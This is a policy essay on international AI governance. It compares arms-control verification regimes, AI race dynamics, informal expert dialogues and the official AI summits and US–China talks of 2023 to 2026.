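Rival powers have accepted much stricter rules than these early ones for AI. Wasil and colleagues studied five international arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the export of sensitive technology, looking for lessons AI negotiators could use.

The ability to check compliance made the greatest difference. Under START I, which reduced nuclear arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) could inspect each other's sites at short notice and keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. They also monitored each other by satellite and agreed not to interfere with that monitoring. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of another, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification.

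The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a biological weapons programme until 1991. More than 50,000 people worked on the programme, and they stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. The outside world found out only when two of the programme's scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992. This is what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of being caught is low. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add checks to the treaty. It said that a cheat could still hide its work, and there was also concern that the checks would expose companies' secrets.

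Inspections have limits. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors can report a violation, but punishing it is usually up to the UN Security Council, where Russia protected Syria after Syria used chemical weapons. In 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, its last nuclear reduction treaty with the United States, and it suspended its participation the following year. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

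Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as a case in which adversaries limited themselves because they recognised a common danger. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to tolerate intrusive inspections of AI only in proportion to the danger they see. In 2018 few governments saw much danger from AI. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated about them, whereas the worst AI accidents were still hypothetical.

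The agreements were also limited in scope. The START treaties covered particular weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, but did not address the rest of the rivalry. The chemical weapons treaty prohibits weapons, while its organisation helps members with peaceful chemistry. The International Atomic Energy Agency also supports civilian nuclear power, so members of both organisations benefit from joining. By comparison, a rule for "AI" in general would affect almost every industry.

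AI lacks some of these advantages. In the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Software that coordinates delivery drones may also coordinate attack drones, and an inspector could tell the difference only by closely examining code and data that a state or company wants to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to mark military systems, for example with distinct hardware, so that others could recognise them. The weakness of this idea is that the states with the most to hide would have to cooperate, though companies might join to keep government contracts.

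These cases count against rivalry as a complete explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union were hardly friendlier in the Cold War than the United States and China were in 2018, yet they agreed to far more. Both feared missiles and could count them. On AI, the American government rejected the commitments themselves, and the talks on weapons stalled over whether to negotiate at all. This suggests that the lack of any way to check compliance was not the main obstacle in 2018. If it had been, governments would probably have said they would accept a rule once inspectors could enforce it.

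### Whether talk of a race helped to start one

Some people object that the experts who warned about an AI race helped to bring it about. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Two developers who each think the other is 70 percent likely to be careful will both finish their tests. If a year of headlines about an arms race lowers that estimate to 60 percent, both will hurry, although neither is more hostile or has anything new to win. Each will then see the other hurrying and conclude that the headlines were right.

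Askell and colleagues saw a similar danger in their own work, which assumed for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit. They warned that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller advised a country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival, since leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. He added that the American government has little influence over this, because companies and individuals seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate.

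Talk of rivalry over AI was common, and safety researchers contributed to it. The Yale essay opens with Putin's remark and two others from 2017. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, compared AI to the technologies that he said had caused two world wars, and Elon Musk thought competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third. By March 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* was writing about "The New Arms Race in AI".

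The reply is that governments already had reasons to compete before they heard talk of an AI race. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in July 2017, two months before Putin and Musk spoke, and it had commercial reasons for doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by hurrying, however much it trusts the other, so keeping quiet about the race would have slowed nobody down. Silence would also have made it impossible to negotiate about the danger.

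Talk of an AI race can make a prisoner's dilemma more or less likely, though both sides of this dispute tend to treat all such talk as alike. Putin's version makes coming first look more valuable, which pushes countries towards the dilemma under the test that Abraham and colleagues propose. The Asilomar researchers warned that a careless winner could harm everyone, itself included, which makes haste look more dangerous and pushes countries away from the dilemma. A politician who hears both messages may remember only the benefits of winning. Nobody seems to have measured which message had more effect on governments in 2017 and 2018, but Kratsios had evidently heard the warning and was not persuaded, and his own government's case for AI repeatedly stressed the need to lead.

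## Whether it was too early, or the meetings were the wrong kind

When Kratsios dismissed "imaginary beasts" in 2018, nobody could have shown him a test that a dangerous AI system would fail. Foresight's participants noted the same year that researchers had no agreed way to score safety. The lack of agreements may therefore have a simpler explanation than rivalry. Negotiators can't write a precise rule about safe systems while experts don't know what makes a system safe.

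Another explanation is that the meetings were the wrong kind, so even a precise rule would have had nobody to adopt it.

If the attempts came too early, later agreements should have become more precise as tests appeared, regardless of who attended the meetings. If the meetings were the wrong kind, agreements should instead have improved once governments sent officials with a mandate, even if the tests were still poor. Governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023, so there are now three years of evidence for comparing the two explanations.

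### The problem of timing

Collingridge's dilemma is that rules are easy to impose early but hard to get right, and by the time they are easier to get right, they are hard to impose because companies have invested and customers depend on the product. As an example of acting too soon, Chesterman cites the United States, which fell behind in stem-cell research after Christian lobbyists won a moratorium in 2001. His example of acting too late is social media, which governments left alone for two decades and whose harms they are now struggling to deal with.

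An early law can also cover the wrong things. Chesterman cites the American computer fraud law of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse. An AI safety treaty written in 2018 could have had similar faults. It would probably have required tests of driverless cars and face recognition, but probably not tests of whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon.

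Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The UN's scientific panel on AI restated the dilemma in its first report, in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel argued that policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

Testing has improved since 2018 but is still unreliable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews research on evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities such as planning a cyberattack. Rewording a question can significantly change a system's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a system might do harm. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

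Even a clear score can be hard to interpret. A system that cannot answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be no help to an amateur. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who suggests starting from evidence that would persuade a government to halt a project, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon, and then working backwards to a test that is practical to run.

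All this makes it understandable that nobody agreed on a pass mark in 2018, but it does not explain as well why nobody agreed on anything else. Governments could have decided whether a company with an unclear test result may release its system unless officials prove it dangerous, or must wait until it proves the system safe. They did not need good tests to decide this, because the choice is about who should bear the risk of a mistake. They could also have asked companies to publish the results of whatever tests they already ran.

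Some researchers now propose a rule based on how much computing power a developer uses to train a system, which officials can measure without knowing whether the system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set the limit anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Supporters treat these limits as a first filter for finding systems that need closer examination. They expect to revise them often, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power.

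Negotiators could have counted calculations in 2018 too, but they would have had trouble justifying a limit, because most of the evidence that systems become more capable fairly regularly as developers use more computing power came later. Timing therefore explains part of the failure, mainly on advanced AI. But relying too much on this explanation is dangerous, because tests will always be imperfect and a government that dislikes a rule can always call it premature, as opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons did in 2018.

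### Talks between people who could not commit anyone

The first Dubai roundtable ended with few clear answers, and no one there had the authority to adopt a global roadmap. A manager from Microsoft could agree that companies should test their systems, but could not make Microsoft do it. Because the quotes were non-attributable, nobody could later quote the manager as having agreed. The organisers of these meetings also mostly invited people already interested in the subject, and often the same ones. Jaan Tallinn, for example, attended the meetings in Tokyo in October 2017 and in Dubai four months later. Reports of broad support from several meetings may therefore have recorded the opinions of one small group several times.

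Defenders of such talks reply that their purpose is to prepare people for agreements that others will negotiate. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, made this case the day before the first government summit opened. They favoured unofficial meetings between technical experts from the United States, China and other countries. People speak more freely when nobody will quote them, and can admit doubts about their own country's policy. They may also come to trust one another, and can check whether they use words to mean the same thing, as the Brookings–Tsinghua experts did when writing their glossary.

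The experts can also correct a false belief that discourages safety work. If Americans think no one in China cares about dangerous AI, and the Chinese think the same about Americans, both have less reason to be careful. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers publish a meeting summary so that outsiders know the concern is mutual. In a stag hunt, that knowledge could be enough to change what both sides do.

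Their main precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain to discuss nuclear weapons. Guest and colleagues think networks of experts seem to have helped nuclear arms control. But Pugwash had difficulties that an AI dialogue could also face. Much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism, and President Johnson's administration kept away for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

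Guest and colleagues therefore advise organisers to find funding that neither side distrusts, and to meet somewhere fairly neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. They recommend a narrow subject and technical questions, which are more likely to have right answers. Facilitators should discourage bargaining and, if the main group gets stuck, split it into smaller ones. Participants should know how little influence some of the others have at home. Otherwise a Chinese scientist may feel deceived when an American laboratory does the opposite of what its researcher recommended.

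The organisers of the earlier meetings followed only some of this advice, most of which nobody had yet written down for AI. The second Dubai roundtable covered 14 subjects, and Foresight's 2018 meeting on the United States and China included nobody from an institution in mainland China. Better organisation might have made both discussions more useful, but it would not have given the participants any authority, and Guest and colleagues do not claim that it would. Their evidence is also fairly thin, since they rely on three earlier cases, handbooks written mainly about violent conflicts, and their own limited experience of such meetings.

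Confidentiality also has drawbacks. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, where AI researchers later wrote their principles, to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. The main organiser, Paul Berg, thinks that inviting journalists made the conference's recommendations more legitimate. The Dubai organisers let in one news outlet, which then called their event a "secretive meeting". Guest and colleagues suggest announcing some participants' names and withholding others. They also warn that secrecy reduces accountability, and may do more harm than good when governments are negotiating.

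Another risk is that participants give away information that helps a rival. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, use the example of training a system on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the system easier to steer, and therefore safer, but it also makes it more useful to an army or a competing company. In 2018, Foresight's participants praised two Western laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, for working together on this method. An American security official would see such cooperation quite differently if one of the laboratories were Chinese.

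Guest and Williams list subjects that carry less risk, such as how companies assess a system before releasing it, which actions should be off limits to everyone, and how to detect abnormal behavior in a system. These cover most of what negotiators would need to discuss to agree a rule on testing before release, so the fear of leaks is not a good reason to avoid one.

### One central body or many

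Some people blamed the lack of results on the number of overlapping bodies working on AI and wanted a single organisation to take charge.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* compares the arguments using the history of trade and environmental agreements. The World Trade Organization shows the advantages of one strong body, because its rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid conflicting with them. Environmental agreements have no central body, and sometimes work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Taking part in one central body is also cheaper for a small country, which cannot send experts to every forum.

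The main objection to a single international organisation is that it would take a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 percent. AI could change a great deal in that time. A single organisation also gives companies one place to lobby, and if it fails, governments may be reluctant to try again.

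Stricter rules can also mean that fewer countries join. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that an American president could accept it without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. An AI organisation strict enough to restrain the leading developers might not include the countries where they work. The paper recommends watching whether the existing bodies start to coordinate before building a new one, since a badly designed central body could be worse than none. It adds that the real obstacle may be conflict between the great powers, which a different structure would not remove.

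In 2024 a UN advisory body counted how many countries had joined the seven most important initiatives on AI. Only the seven members of the G7 had joined all of them, and a hundred countries had joined none, according to Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher. The count is a good argument for a wider forum, because people in those hundred countries use AI systems under rules that their governments had no part in writing. But a small membership does not guarantee strict rules, since the G7 countries did much of this work without most other countries and still produced mostly non-binding texts.

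When governments discussed the matter at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, Chesterman recalls, they neither wanted an ambitious new institution nor had the money for one. They agreed instead to set up the scientific panel and a series of meetings called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China has since gone ahead with its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which focuses on chip and mineral supplies and had 24 signatories by then. A single body for AI therefore looks less likely than it did in 2020.

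### The summits of 2023 to 2026

The official meetings since 2023 can be ranked on the same five steps as the earlier ones.

| Date | Meeting or text | Parties | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United States, China, more than 20 other countries | 2 |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | American and Chinese officials | 1 |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments on advanced AI | 16 companies at first | 3 |
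| Nov 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Presidents Biden and Xi | Between 2 and 3 |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | 2 |
| Feb 2026 | American speech at the New Delhi summit | United States | None (a refusal) |
| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | UN member states, companies, civil society | 1 |
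| Sept–Nov 2026 | Dialogue on "super intelligence" | United States and China | 1 so far |

Ministers and officials with mandates attended the British summit at Bletchley Park. Like the OECD's 2019 principles, their declaration did not oblige anyone to act. But it acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, a danger that the OECD and the G20 had left out of their texts and that both the United States and China now accepted.

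The summit also led several governments to set up institutes to test advanced systems, which complicates the argument about timing. Governments may need good tests before they can agree on a precise rule, but they are unlikely to pay for those tests until they agree that there is a danger. If so, a vague early declaration can help governments reach a precise one. This is the strongest defence of Bletchley and, to some extent, of the earlier lists of principles, though those led to much less testing.

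The first commitments on advanced AI to reach step 3 came six months later, at a summit in Seoul held by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies made them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, stating how it would test its systems for severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a system if it could not keep the risk below that level.

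Outsiders could check on the due date which companies had published a framework. Most of the leading American companies had, but several other signatories had not. The promise to hold back a dangerous system is much harder to check, because each company sets its own limit, runs most of the tests, and can rewrite the limit if it finds it inconvenient.

Seoul fits both explanations to some degree. Tests for dangerous abilities existed by 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI report using some of them. The parties also had authority over the laboratories, unlike the researchers at Asilomar and Tokyo. But the tests were still too weak to prove a system safe, so the companies promised to publish a method instead of promising to meet a standard. The technology would not have prevented a similar promise in 2018. A company could have promised to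 describe whatever safety testing it did, even if the description was short.

The next two summits weakened the case that better tests lead to firmer agreements. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a general statement that China and most other participants accepted. British officials complained that it did not make clear how governance would work in practice or deal properly with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British therefore seem to have wanted a more definite text, and the Americans less regulation.

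Chesterman writes that many attendees found Paris more like a trade show than a forum for managing AI, and that the British and American safety institutes both changed their names. A year later, in New Delhi, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether, while the Indian hosts emphasised sharing AI's benefits among nations.

The American government was still interested in testing. Its renamed institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced that it would also evaluate systems from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. In June, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced systems before releasing them. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what officials should test for. By 2026 the United States had a domestic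 version of the simple rule about testing before release, so ignorance about testing cannot explain why it still did not want an international one.

The first UN Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was an even clearer test of whether official meetings do better. All 193 member states had a seat, and companies, scientists and campaigners also took part. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who talked about economic growth and adopting AI. The meeting belongs on step 1, because governments exchanged views and heard from the scientific panel, whose chairs had chosen not to recommend any policies.

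The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions in a wide consultation beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own AI abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. Many of the officials in Geneva had the authority that participants in Dubai had lacked, but their governments were more interested in catching up than in restraining the leaders. That is a reasonable priority for a country with few computers and no advanced AI company.

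Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which participants were divided about the result. Several thought it was the first real chance for poorer countries to influence the rules, while others found it abstract and could not see what would follow. The UN has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments called the meeting constructive and published their own accounts, but they issued no joint statement and announced no project. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the technology and geopolitics newsletter Geopolitechs, describes the meeting as more like setting up the table than trying to produce results.

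The delegations had come for somewhat different reasons. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations with the United States. The White House and the State Department sent specialists in AI safety and technology. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on buying American chips. Although everyone present represented a government, the meeting produced no more in writing than the unofficial ones had.

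Biden and Xi's statement that November on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons is more specific than any of the summit declarations, because it names two parties and one kind of decision. But neither president promised a particular action, and outsiders can't inspect either country's nuclear command to check whether a person is in charge. The statement belongs between steps 2 and 3, like OpenAI's promise to assist a rival.

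The statement is some evidence in favour of official talks, since only the presidents could have made it. It also depended little on better testing, because people can decide that an AI system should not launch nuclear missiles without measuring how capable it is.

The two governments returned to the subject in 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between governments on AI. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them up while the two countries were competing.

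By September he was more willing to commit. During Xi's visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to the CBS News headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

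Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan in a November speech, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik. Each government would promptly warn the other about serious incidents through a direct channel. He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced systems before release. The channel could reach step 3 if the governments agreed what counts as a serious incident and how quickly they must report it. Otherwise, a government that didn't report an accident could say the accident wasn't serious enough.

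Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His wording changed during the interview, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

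These would be very different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The attack complies with the last version because a human launched the operation, but it breaks the first because no person decided which lorry or house to hit. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have argued about this difference for more than a decade, and an oral summary cannot settle it.

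No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the American state broadcaster. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported only a broader remark by Xi, who called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

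Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Four days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough at the summit. The dialogue stays on step 1 until the governments publish a text.

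Still, in May Trump had thought it hard to combine guardrails with competition, and by November he was promising them. The tests had improved little in those six months and he was meeting the same Chinese president, so a more likely cause is that the danger had begun to look real. KJZZ mentions a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump replaced his cyber director. Chesterman observed mid-year that concern about cyberattacks was making the administration more willing to examine new systems.

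This fits Chesterman's view that major changes to international institutions require a crisis. Governments created the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. He allows for exceptions such as the ozone treaty, which governments agreed quickly. If he is broadly right, the people who met in 2018 were too early politically as well as technically, because no AI disaster had yet frightened their governments.

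Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. He wants them to develop these scenarios "before paying a terrible price". Unofficial talks would suit this work, since officials may not want to describe their own army's possible mistakes to a rival.

### Whether companies hold the power to decide

Chesterman thinks people who design international institutions for AI often overlook who would have to obey them. His essay reviews a book by Matthijs Maas, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper on centralisation. Maas often discusses what "we" should do about AI, and Chesterman counted more than 400 uses of the word. He objects that this "we" includes governments and companies that have different kinds of power and may not want the same things.

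Chesterman argues that the most important decisions about advanced AI are what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A few companies make most of these decisions. They also own much of the computing power and employ many of the experts whom a regulator would need. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted at the Summit of the Future, governments commit to keeping their technology laws consistent with human rights but only "call on" companies to respect those rights.

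If Chesterman is right, the meetings in 2018 would have lacked the people who decide whether a laboratory finishes its tests, even if governments had sent their most senior diplomats to every one. The Seoul commitments support him, because the first text on advanced AI to reach step 3 came from companies. The dispute he describes between the American defence department and Anthropic early in 2026 also supports him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the department not to use the company's system for lethal decisions or mass surveillance. He wanted a contract to set a limit that governments had failed to agree on in more than ten years of talks about autonomous weapons.

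In June, Trump responded by ordering officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. States can also cut off supplies, as the United States has done by restricting exports of advanced chips, and the European Union can fine companies that break its AI Act. Chesterman accepts that states keep formidable powers. He adds that these depend on who is in office, since the Trump administration declined to enforce a January 2025 rule that would have controlled exports of certain advanced AI systems themselves.

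Competition also limits companies' power. As Chesterman says, the power to decide about a system lies largely with the company that builds it. But a company that delays its own system cannot make its rivals wait. The power to stop a race lies mostly with states, because only a government can require every company in its territory to delay. For companies in both the United States and China, that would take both governments.

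His argument explains the earlier meetings less well, because companies took part in them. Several sent managers and researchers to Dubai in 2018 and to the OECD's expert group, though these people could not promise to delay a product. Their chief executives could have, but Wallach found in 2020 that companies were no keener than the leading nations on an international body with real enforcement powers. Chesterman similarly observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

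More senior people have attended meetings since. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the G7's leaders. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online with several commitments about AI. The declarations did not mention the G7's own reporting scheme for advanced AI, which ministers had updated the month before. In July the ITU launched a commission in which presidents sit with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who have no internet access.
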